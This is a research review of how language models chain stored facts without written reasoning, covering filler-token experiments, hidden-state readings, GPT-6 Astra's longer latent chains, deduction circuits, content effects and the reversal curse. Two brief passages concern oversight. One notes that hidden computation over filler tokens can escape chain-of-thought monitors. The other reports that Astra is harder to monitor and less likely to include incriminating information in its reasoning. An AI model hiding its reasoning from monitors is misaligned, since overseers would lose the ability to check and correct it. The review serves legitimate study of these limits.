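Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. If each extra hop had reduced Gemini's right answers by the same proportion, its score would have fallen from 34% to about 19%. It fell further, as we would expect if the model didn't have enough layers to finish, though the four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways.

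Missing knowledge explains few of the failures, at least for Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single hops right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. But a model can know a fact without recalling it readily. On two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt suggests, with low confidence, that Gemini's score fell because it is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the easier set left out.

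Gemini 3 Pro may have reasoned before answering, which is an additional reason to doubt its results. Users cannot switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt started its reply for it and marked the answer wrong if any reasoning came back. But he used the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI companies, and OpenRouter might sometimes have failed to return reasoning that took place. He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that such a problem greatly inflated the results. Gemini's poor scores on four-hop questions are evidence against hidden reasoning, because a model that was writing out its steps should have done much better. He also limited replies to 20 tokens, which would leave little room for reasoning, and the scores hardly changed when he removed the limit.

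### Several facts at once, or one after another

Greenblatt also asked models to recall numbers separately and add them. One question was Euler's age at death plus the atomic number of uranium. Neither lookup depends on the other, so a model can do both at the same time. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this question right in all 128 attempts.

The researcher Leo Gao had proposed it in January 2023 as a test of whether models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps by 2026. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 76 + 6 = 82, so the answer is lead. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without.

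Larger sets of similar questions showed the same contrast. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the simple sums right when the prompt repeated the question five times, but only 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. With filler tokens, Gemini's score fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The sets differed slightly in which facts they used, but not enough to explain such large drops. The models can easily name an element when given its atomic number, but they have difficulty starting that lookup from a number they have only just calculated.

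The small networks trained on invented facts showed a similar contrast, since they could compare unpractised facts but not chain them.

Even the parallel task becomes hard with more numbers, though. Greenblatt found that models were better at adding the answers to several questions than at following a chain with the same number of hops, but by less than he had expected. When Gemini had six numbers to add, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, which was typically near 300, so retrieving the facts may have been less of a problem than adding them exactly.

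Opus 4.5 did far better on chains when the prompt supplied the facts in lookup tables, so the main obstacle was using stored facts in sequence rather than following a chain.

### Why contentless text can help

Filler text that counts to 300 raised Gemini's accuracy by 14 percentage points on two-hop questions and nearly doubled its score on three-hop questions. It seems odd that counting should help a model name an element. Greenblatt's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that filler did not help older models but raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics, again with no written reasoning.

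Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute, and each can attend to the question. It does not add layers, so the longest possible chain of dependent steps stays the same. The extra positions could still make success more likely if retrieving a fact at any one position is unreliable, or if one position has too much to represent at once.

Repeating the question worked about as well in Greenblatt's tests. Repetition may help for the additional reason that every word of the second copy can draw on the whole question, whereas early words in the first copy can't draw on later ones.

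Filler helps some models more than others. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Opus models gained the most, while GLM-5 had no significant gain. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, as its multiplication accuracy was already 98.5% without filler and rose to 100% with it.

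### Reading what a model computes over the dots

Researchers need access to a model's hidden states to find out what happens at the filler positions, and companies do not provide that access for Gemini or Claude. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks therefore studied two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, in *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026). The table gives each model's accuracy without filler and with one of the more helpful amounts of filler.

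| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in an unstated name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |

The letter task is most like the Dallas question. The capital of the Indian state of Haryana is Chandigarh, so the model has to retrieve "Chandigarh" before it can answer "h". Both models gained more on problems that required only calculations with numbers given in the prompt and no stored facts. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these rose from 31% to 61%.

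Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped DeepSeek about equally when it had to add a number to one fact, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because the model can't use the question while processing tokens that come before it.

The team first examined attention. Without filler, the position that produces DeepSeek's answer attends directly to the question. With filler, that position attends much less to the question and more to the filler, which has taken in information from the question. The filler positions therefore carry information from the question to the answer.

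The logit lens shows some of that information. When DeepSeek added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number was easiest to read early in the filler and the second somewhat later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. For tungsten and carbon, the lens would show 74, then 6, then 80.

To test whether the model used these values, the researchers ran it on two questions that differed only in the fact to recall, such as Mozart's age or another person's. They then copied what attention reads at the filler positions from the first run into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose in the second run from about 96th place among the possible tokens to about 11th, and it became the model's top answer in 13% of cases. So the filler positions clearly influence the answer but seldom determine it alone.

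A more selective test used sums of two atomic numbers, along with 50 dots. The dots and their surrounding tokens took up 53 positions. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all 53, while copying the other 41 had little effect. This is much better evidence than a readable number alone, because it shows that the positions where the number can be read also produce most of the effect.

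Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate values without being told what to look for. They collected the words that the logit lens ranked highly at the filler positions, removed those common to all questions, and gave the top 50 to another language model, which did not see the question. Its first two guesses included the right values in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and the model under study.

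The hidden states do contain the intermediate values, but these percentages also partly reflect the second model's guesses from context. For example, a list containing 93, the atomic number of neptunium, might also contain "Neptune" or "Np", from which the model could infer the number. When the researchers replaced both correct numbers in the list with random ones, the second model still named both correct numbers in 39% of cases for DeepSeek and 28% for Kimi. When they removed everything except numbers from the list, its accuracy for DeepSeek fell from 82% to 36%.

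### When both facts are there and the answer is still wrong

The same readings help locate errors. The next table gives results for sums of two atomic numbers with ten filler dots. The first two columns show how often the two atomic numbers were the two highest-ranked numbers in the readings, and the last two show how often the correct sum was among the top two.

| Model | Both facts, right answers | Both facts, wrong answers | Sum, right answers | Sum, wrong answers |
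|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34% | 55% | 22% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 72% | 82% | 11% | 1% |

The facts were easier to read when the model got the sum wrong, partly because the sum did not take one of the top two places. The researchers conclude that most failures on this task happen because the model retrieves the facts but doesn't combine them.

The missing sum is weak evidence for this. In the last layers, the logit lens mostly shows the answer the model is about to give, so we would hardly expect it to show the right sum just before a wrong answer. The presence of both facts is more informative, because a model that had failed to retrieve them could not have represented them so clearly.

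This failure also differs from a failed second hop, because a model can add two atomic numbers without using one fact to find the other. The letter task does involve a sequence, finding the capital and then its last letter, and the errors there were more mixed. When DeepSeek gave the wrong letter, the capital's name was among the top two words in 48% of cases, compared with 58% when it gave the right letter. For Kimi, the figures were 42% and 58%. Some of these errors therefore seem to begin with a failure to retrieve the city, while in others the model had the city but not its last letter.

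A model can do multi-step computation while writing only a row of dots, so people who monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought can miss it. Reading the model's hidden states can recover some of this computation in simple tasks with a single clear intermediate value, but nobody has shown that this works when a model is trying to conceal what it is computing.

### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

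Newer models have exceeded Gemini 3 Pro's limit of about three hops. In September 2026, Subramani tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written questions and told them to give the answer as the first token. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 responses from each model.

One group of questions is especially useful because the longer versions add steps to the start of the same chain. In the shortest version, the model must work out which inventor gave Belgrade's international airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it.

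| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as the birthplace of Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

The chains have three to six hops if we count each lookup as a hop, including finding the number of letters in the surname. Astra did well on chains of up to five hops but did poorly on chains of six.

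All four questions have the same answer, which makes the comparison cleaner but also creates a possible shortcut. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess the right airport without identifying the city. But if Astra had always done this, its accuracy would not have fallen from 100% to 20% as the description of the city grew longer. Subramani acknowledges that Astra may have skipped steps in some questions, but thinks this unlikely for most of them.

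The test is small, and Subramani does not present it as systematic. It also can't measure how much better Astra is than Gemini 3 Pro, because the two models answered different questions. The comparison with Sol is more reliable, since Astra did at least as well on each of the 24 questions.

Results on a broader set of tasks are similar. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long a task a model can complete without written reasoning, with length defined as the time a person would need. The task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra got nearly everything right in many of the tests. Based on models up to April 2026, the same team had expected this figure to pass 7 minutes only by 2028. Astra's improvement was clearest on tasks with steps that depend on one another, including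 multi-hop lookup.

Subramani suggests that Astra improved because it runs through its layers more than once, but this explanation is still disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the original press report for causing undue alarm and said that they had limited Astra's use of the looped design. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than to looping. Subramani finds this unsatisfying because a more intelligent model would still need some mechanism for retrieving and using more facts in sequence. Raschka points out that a larger ordinary model could also do more of its computation without writing it down.

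OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, but its reasons concern what the model writes. It says Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

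## Deduction from premises stated in the prompt

When a model gets a question about stored facts wrong, it may have failed to recall the facts or failed to combine them. Researchers can test the combining alone by stating the premises in the prompt. Here is the Dallas question in that form:

Dallas is in the state of Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin. Therefore, the capital of the state containing Dallas is

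This version doesn't keep recall out, because a model that ignored both premises could still produce "Austin" from memory. Made-up names do better:

Dax is in the state of Wug. The capital of Wug is Zorp. Therefore, the capital of the state containing Dax is

"Zorp" follows by the same pattern, and no model can have memorised it. But the model still doesn't have to combine anything, since Zorp is the only capital in the prompt. Adding a second chain removes this shortcut:

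Mip is in the state of Tolg. The capital of Tolg is Brun.

Now there are two capitals, and only the link through Wug shows which one goes with Dax. Researchers call the irrelevant chain a distractor.

### Guessing between two chains

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B prompts like these, with made-up names, on several topics, such as species, genera and families. Adding one distractor halved the probability of the right answer on every topic. The name at the end of the distractor chain was then about as probable as the right answer, so the model was in effect choosing between them at random. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also failed when the prompt contained distractors.

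The team trained a three-layer transformer from scratch on strings of symbols that each contained five chains, to find out how a network might guess and learn to do better. During the first 400 training steps or so, it learned to pick one of the five end names at random. After about 800 steps, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

The network guessed by cancelling out the bridge names. In our example, "Wug" appears once as the place where Dax is and once as the place whose capital is Zorp. The network added support for a name in the first role and subtracted it in the second, which left support only for the end names. This method can't distinguish Zorp from Brun, because both are end names.

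After the jump, the network used one layer for each of these steps:

1. Each premise's second name copies the first. The position of "Wug" in the first premise now also holds "Dax", and the position of "Zorp" also holds "Wug".
2. The last position, which holds "Dax" from the question, attends to the place that received the copy of "Dax" and fetches "Wug" from it.
3. The last position then attends to the place that received the copy of "Wug" and fetches "Zorp".

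The network composes the premises in the prompt, and this works for any names, as a deduction should. Skipping the network's MLP layers left its accuracy nearly unchanged. That makes sense because the prompt supplies every fact, whereas the original Dallas question depends on facts stored largely in MLP layers.

This method needs k + 1 layers for k hops. The doubling method that Sanford and colleagues described needs fewer layers for long chains, but both methods need three layers for two hops, so doubling had no advantage on this task.

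Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one distractor chain alongside the relevant one. Afterwards the model gave the right answer a high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. A method that worked only for two chains would have failed on five, so Llama had probably learned something like the sequential lookup. However, this evidence comes from Llama's answers, not from tracing its attention heads.

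### A seven-sentence question and a set of lookup tables

Newer models have the same difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* tested 64 newly trained models on what it calls arguably the simplest latent two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, such as 1987 for Ann. Three more sentences each say that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The prompt then asks for Bob's birth year. A random guess among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

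Almost every model stayed within five points of that rate. The only exceptions were ordinary transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which reached about 50%. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/3, so 50% corresponds to solving only a quarter of them. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. Every model scored at least 99% when the short prompt stated the year directly, so the low scores did not come from trouble finding a stated fact.

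The order of the sentences should have helped the model. Ann's birth year comes before the statement that Bob was born in the same year, so the model could look up the year as it processes that statement. The final question would then require only one more lookup.

Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables in the prompt, such as a list of years and the physics Nobel laureate for each, so that it could look up facts instead of recalling them. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of four-hop ones. The tables contained real facts, so recall may have helped a little, but Opus 4.5 failed most of these questions without the tables.

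Scale probably accounts for part of the contrast. Among the transformers in *Physics of Language Models*, those with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters performed at chance, and only the largest did better. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus 4.5, but the model is presumably much larger and was trained on far more text.

The models also differ in training. The 8-billion-parameter models had only learned to predict web text, while Opus 4.5 had also been trained extensively on instructions and problems. *Physics of Language Models* argues, based on earlier experiments on other skills, that a skill missing after pretraining is hard to add later, and recommends mixing simple two-hop examples into the pretraining text early. The fine-tuning of Llama 2 is evidence against this, since 1,000 examples were enough to teach the skill. But those examples closely resembled the test prompts, and nobody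 checked whether the skill transferred to other kinds of question.

The table format also makes the task easier because each entry sits beside its value, so a hop requires only an exact match between two strings. In the birth-year question, by contrast, the model has to use a sentence that relates two people without mentioning a year. Repetition, which also helped with stored facts, gives Opus 4.5 a further advantage. Neither study varied scale, training and format separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

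Llama 3 8B combined two invented facts better than chance when one prompt stated both, so not all small models fail at this.

### A circuit for syllogisms

A syllogism links two terms through a third. In "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C", the middle term B has the same role as Texas. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the circuit, or small set of components, that lets GPT-2 Medium complete such arguments. They gave the model the premises and the words "Therefore, all A are", then compared the scores it gave to C and B.

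GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, reaches the correct answer, C, indirectly. Some attention heads in the early layers copy the term that followed "All A are" earlier in the prompt, which supports the wrong answer, B. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice. A head in layer 11 then suppresses B, and later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, so the model answers C.

Suppressing the repeated term resembles the cancellation in the network whose answers were still guesses. Suppression gives the right answer when the prompt contains one chain, but it would not choose correctly between two. A fair test of whether this circuit deduces the answer would add a distractor, or an invalid argument in which the middle term also appears twice, such as "All A are B, all C are B". Kim and colleagues found the circuit without using either.

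The circuit was tested with both letters and real words to see whether it depended on what the terms meant. For letters, it was necessary (accuracy fell without it) and sufficient (it worked with the other attention heads disabled). For real words, it was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans", and not when a premise was false, as in "All people are blond". Other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, evidently affected the result.

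Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The first term, A, should not affect whether C scores higher than B. Replacing A had almost no average effect on arguments made of letters, but it considerably reduced the right answer's lead in arguments made of real words. The size of this reduction varied widely between arguments.

Later small models did better, but content still affected their accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed 100% of the letter syllogisms, 81% of the syllogisms with true premises and 70% of those with false premises. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figures were 100%, 99% and 90%.

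### Circuits for "and", "or" and "implies"

Studies of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and", "or" and "implies", have used larger models and included distractors. A typical problem in *A Implies B* (2024) gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and states that A is true, B is false and D is true. The model must give the truth value of C and write a short proof. To begin the proof correctly with "A", it must choose the right rule and then the right fact before it writes anything.

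In Gemma 2 9B, four groups of attention heads act in order. The first locates the rule for C, the second moves that information to the end of the prompt, the third finds the relevant fact, and the fourth selects the answer. One head that locates the rule puts over 85% of its attention on the rule's conclusion. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B contain similar groups. This sequence looks more like a procedure than the syllogism circuit does, though the models got 14–30% of the problems wrong.

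*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used problems covering 11 logical rules, which models had to answer immediately with "True" or "False". Some problems had two hops, so the model first had to work out an intermediate value. In four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, the given facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it does not simply reflect the order of the text.

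Each pair consisted of a problem and a version with a fact changed so that the answer flipped. The analysis included only pairs where the model got both right, which independent guesses would do a quarter of the time. The two Qwen3 models got both right in 75–77% of pairs when the facts came first, but Llama did so in only 38% and Mistral in 35%. Many of the Llama and Mistral pairs could therefore be lucky guesses, so the evidence for a shared procedure is strongest for Qwen3.

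Both studies used only letters as variables. Their circuits work for any letter, but the experiments did not test whether they work as well on statements that agree or conflict with what the model learned in training. The syllogism circuit is the only one here that has been tested this way, and it was sensitive to content.

### Believable conclusions

Content affects people's reasoning too. Many people accept the argument "all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays", but far fewer accept the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays". Both versions are invalid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students. Psychologists call this influence of a conclusion's believability a content effect.

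In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave new problems of this kind to people and to models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. People and models both did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. Their main error was the same, a tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was true. Syllogisms that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models too. Believability did not affect accuracy on very easy problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas.

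They also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, you need to turn over D and 7, but many people choose 3 instead of 7. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians got this version right less than half the time. People find the task much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Realistic rules helped the models too, although the benefit was only marginally significant for two of the five.

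More recent models show the same effect on syllogisms. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models to judge whether arguments were valid. Here is the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B when it had to answer immediately:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

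Their measure of the content effect is the average gain in accuracy when a conclusion's believability matches the argument's validity. A true conclusion raised accuracy by 39 percentage points for valid arguments, and a false conclusion raised it by about 31 points for invalid ones. The average is 0.348 on a scale where 0 means that believability makes no difference and 1 means that it decides every judgement.

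When the model wrote a chain of thought, the effect fell to 0.096. For Qwen3 14B, the better model, it nearly disappeared, falling from 0.213 to 0.014. Writing out the steps significantly reduced the effect across all ten models.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the content effect to how the models represent validity and truth. To find a direction for validity, they averaged the hidden states for arguments the model labelled valid and subtracted the average for those it labelled invalid. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using statements the model labelled true or false. The two directions were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53–0.64, compared with at most 0.13 between validity and a control such as "is a broader category than". Adding the truth direction to a hidden state could change the model's answer from "invalid" to "valid". Content effects were also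 larger in models whose two directions were more similar.

The 2026 SemEval Task 11 competition scored systems on accuracy and on how little the believability of an argument's content affected their judgments. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that the small model Qwen 3 4B was weak at syllogisms and strongly affected by content, but was useful for translating arguments into formulas that a separate logic program could check. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes another system that combines a language model with formal checking. A logic program checks only an argument's form, so believability can affect its result only if it leads the language model to mistranslate the argument. These results are for small and medium-sized open models and don't show how large the effect is in the strongest commercial ones.

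### Conditionals

A different mistake is to conclude from "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and "Sue was at the wedding" that Mary was there. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on valid arguments and on invalid ones like this one. Some of the arguments also contained "might" or "must". When models had to answer only "yes" or "no", average accuracy ranged from 45% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.1 405B scored highest.

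To check whether the models were relying on knowledge of the world, the team wrote versions with nonsense words, in which a flugel is blimmed or zargled. Answers to the two versions had a correlation of 0.85, so the models responded largely to the form of these arguments, even when they answered wrongly. This is consistent with the content effects, which are strongest when a model is already inclined to accept or reject the conclusion. These arguments concerned matters such as whether Mary was at a wedding, about which nobody has prior beliefs.

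Even the best models made basic errors with "might" and "must", and some of their verdicts were inconsistent with one another. A chain of thought reduced mistakes. But these scores are for 29 models from 2024 or earlier, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve a fact in the opposite direction from the one in training. For example, a model that learns that the fictional Daphne Barrington is the director of the film *A Journey Through Time* may be unable to answer who directed that film. A two-hop question about the birthplace of the film's director would then fail at the first hop, even though the model has in one sense learned the fact.

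Reversing a statement is not always a valid deduction, since "Dallas is a city" does not imply that a city is Dallas. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task with an explicit inverse relation. If A stands in relation R to B, the task tests whether the model can get from B back to A by R⁻¹. For example, the inverse of "is in the state of" is "contains the city of". Inferring one from the other still depends on what the words mean. Holliday and colleagues make the same point about inferring that B is to the right of A because A is to the left of B, which they don't count as logical inference in the strict sense.

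Ordinary training explains the failure fairly well. A model trained to predict the next word learns to produce the film's title after reading "Daphne Barrington", but is never trained to produce her name after reading the title. In Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, models trained this way scored near 0% on four sets of reversed questions, even though the training data showed many other facts in both directions, which should have taught them that the relations were reversible.

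Gemma 3 4B answered reversed questions more accurately after the researchers fine-tuned it on sentences with a part blanked out, each followed by the complete sentence. Its accuracy rose to 45% for the fictional celebrities and about 17% for comparisons between nonsense words. A small network trained from scratch reached 99.5% on a simpler set. All three scores fell to 0% when the researchers never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for.

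The models do not seem to have learned a general way to reverse a fact. Hidden states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a simple linear classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. These results fit two separately stored entries better than one two-way entry, though they don't rule out a more complicated connection. As of April 2026, the reversal curse persisted under ordinary training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and a remedy could correct the answers without making the model store a fact as one two-way entry.

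A model can still reverse a statement in the prompt. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that language models use information in a prompt much more flexibly than information in their weights. Attention can start from the film's title and find the name beside it, while recalling a stored fact seems to require the particular input that training linked to it.

### Which documents influence an answer

If recall depends on particular stored facts and deduction on a general pattern, they should also depend on different training documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

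Removing a document and retraining the model would show its influence directly, but doing this for millions of documents is impossible. The team instead estimated how the log probability f of an answer would change if training had given document x slightly more weight:

influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

∇L(x) measures how training on the document would push the model's weights, and ∇f measures how the answer changes with those weights. H is the curvature of the training loss around the current weights, which determines how far a push would move them.

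The team ranked 5 million documents for each question and searched the top 500 for the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, a document that influenced one question often influenced others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, appeared in the top 100 most influential documents for all 20 slope questions with the larger model. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. The models relied on documents that contained the fact for factual questions and on documents that demonstrated the method for mathematical ones.

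Answers to random sums may rarely appear in text, but the researchers found documents containing solution steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and these documents were not among the most influential. A more serious limitation is that they ranked only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents with a large influence, though they consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics. The influence estimates also ignore later fine-tuning and cover only the weights in MLP layers.

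The models wrote out their working on the mathematical questions, so the study compares recall with written procedures. It does not show whether an answer given without written working, such as "Austin", depends on documents about Texas, on documents that show how to link facts, or on both. The same method could test this.

### Deducing in writing

When a model writes out a deduction, each conclusion can serve as a premise for the next step. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied models of 4 to 14 billion parameters as they reasoned this way from a list of facts and rules. The models were least certain when deciding which premise to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply, and the words between these decisions were mostly routine.

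For each decision, the team patched attention heads from a normal run into a run with altered premises or rules. Let D be the score of the normally correct word minus the score of the word that the alteration makes correct. They measured how much of the normal behaviour returned:

sufficiency = (D_patched − D_altered) / (D_normal − D_altered)

About 3% of the attention heads restored most of it. Disabling these heads severely reduced accuracy on two standard tests of deduction, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. The models still produced text in the right format, but the logic was faulty. General knowledge also suffered, though less, so these heads are important for deduction but not used only for it.

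Small models are unreliable at this. On the team's own problems, Qwen3 8B got about 65% of the individual steps right and Llama 3.1 8B about 50%. The strongest current models do much better. They can deduce at length when they write out their steps, and some of their proofs have passed a computer check. One is OpenAI's October 2026 proof that random choices add no power to computers with very little memory, which has a version in the proof checker Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, however believable the conclusion is. When a model fails a two-hop question that it must answer at once, it has reached a limit on what it can compute before its first word, not on its ability to deduce.

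## Whether recalling linked facts counts as reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues call what Claude 3.5 Haiku does with the Dallas sentence "genuine two-step reasoning". Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, discuss questions that require a model to combine two facts, and prefer the term "statistical inference". The two groups expect different things of reasoning, so they could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the model is reasoning.

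Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about what makes a sequence of thoughts count as reasoning long before language models existed. The answer "Austin" meets the least strict of their standards and probably fails the strictest. Whether it meets the others often depends on details of the second hop that are still unknown from the experiments.

### Associations and rules

When you work out the change at a cash register, sometimes the answer just comes to you, and sometimes you have to do the arithmetic. Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, attributes these experiences to two systems. The associative system, as Sloman defines it, reflects how similar things are and which things have occurred close together in time. The rule-based system works on symbols with logical content and variables, which are slots that anything of the right kind can fill.

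Sloman calls both the associative system and the rule-based system systems of reasoning. On that usage, even a direct link from Dallas to Austin would produce associative reasoning. The open question is whether the model also has a rule, such as "find the state that contains x, then find the capital of that state".

Replacing Texas with Georgia inside Haiku changed the answer to "Atlanta". This could happen if the swap put a new value into such a slot, but also if the model follows a chain of associations. If it learned one link from Texas to Austin and another from Georgia to Atlanta, changing the state would change the capital even without a general rule.

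Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, argued that Sloman's distinction was too loose and suggested tightening it with explicit models of each kind of process. A network with inspectable weights is a very explicit model, and it sharpens the question. Under additive recall, "Texas" makes "Austin" a more likely answer whatever the question asks, whereas in a lookup it does so only in combination with "capital". But even the lookup could be one of fifty entries, one for each state, that the network learned separately. To show that the network follows a rule, researchers would have to find machinery that all fifty cases share and that passes the result of one lookup to the next. The "say a capital" features are shared, but they seem to encode the kind of answer required rather than the result of a lookup.

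Sloman's main evidence for two systems is that people can believe two contradictory answers to the same problem at once. But when Llama 2 7B is asked about the spouse of Mozart's mother, it builds up support for both "Maria" and "Leopold", using the same kinds of attention and MLP neurons for both. This suggests that a conflict between two answers need not come from two different kinds of system.

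### Inference without awareness

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Inferential Transitions* that inference can be fast, automatic and unconscious. They cite an experiment in which people saw a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds, then p for 50 milliseconds between two masking images that kept them from noticing it. Flashing p made q easier to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. A mere association between p and q should have helped in both cases.

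By this standard, a model that answers in a single pass, with no written steps, may still be reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum care about two other properties. One is that inference responds to evidence. If you learn that bananas are really red and that someone has been tricking you, you stop inferring that a thing is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. Reasons don't change an association between A and B in this way. It weakens only when you repeatedly encounter A without B and B without A, which psychologists call extinction.

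The other property is that inference follows a logical rule, one that applies whatever the thoughts are about. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a system with a fixed routine that goes from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet". The routine is a rule, but it isn't a logical one, because it works only for rain and streets.

They define a "bare inferential transition" roughly as a step from a thought A to a thought B, where both have parts arranged somewhat like the words of a sentence. The system's design must include a rule that applies to A because of how its parts are arranged and that yields B, and no other factor may produce the transition. For example, a mind with the right rule goes from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and would do the same for other adjectives and nouns.

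Their example closest to the Dallas question is the step from "Apples are red" to "Apples are coloured". If the premise is true, so is the conclusion, but the general pattern "X is Y, so X is Z" is not a valid rule. They hold that you infer the conclusion only if you also think that red things are coloured, and use that thought. Otherwise you have made an associative transition between two thoughts that happen to be related in meaning.

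To infer "Austin" in this sense, a model would need to represent that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, then combine the two by a rule that has nothing to do with geography. The traces of Haiku show active Texas features at the right time, but they don't show a structured thought that Dallas is *in* Texas, which would be more than having Texas in mind. The second premise is a bigger problem because, as far as the traces show, the fact about Austin never appears as a thought. It sits in the weights, where it turns Texas and "capital" into Austin, much as the routine in the example turns rain into wet streets. A model could compose stored facts flawlessly and still fail this standard, because the second fact would be acting as the rule instead of as a premise the rule applies to.

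A defender of the model could reply that retrieving a premise is not part of the inference. When a person reasons about Dallas, they recall the capital of Texas, and nobody requires that recall to work by logic. Only the step that uses the result of one retrieval in the next has to be general.

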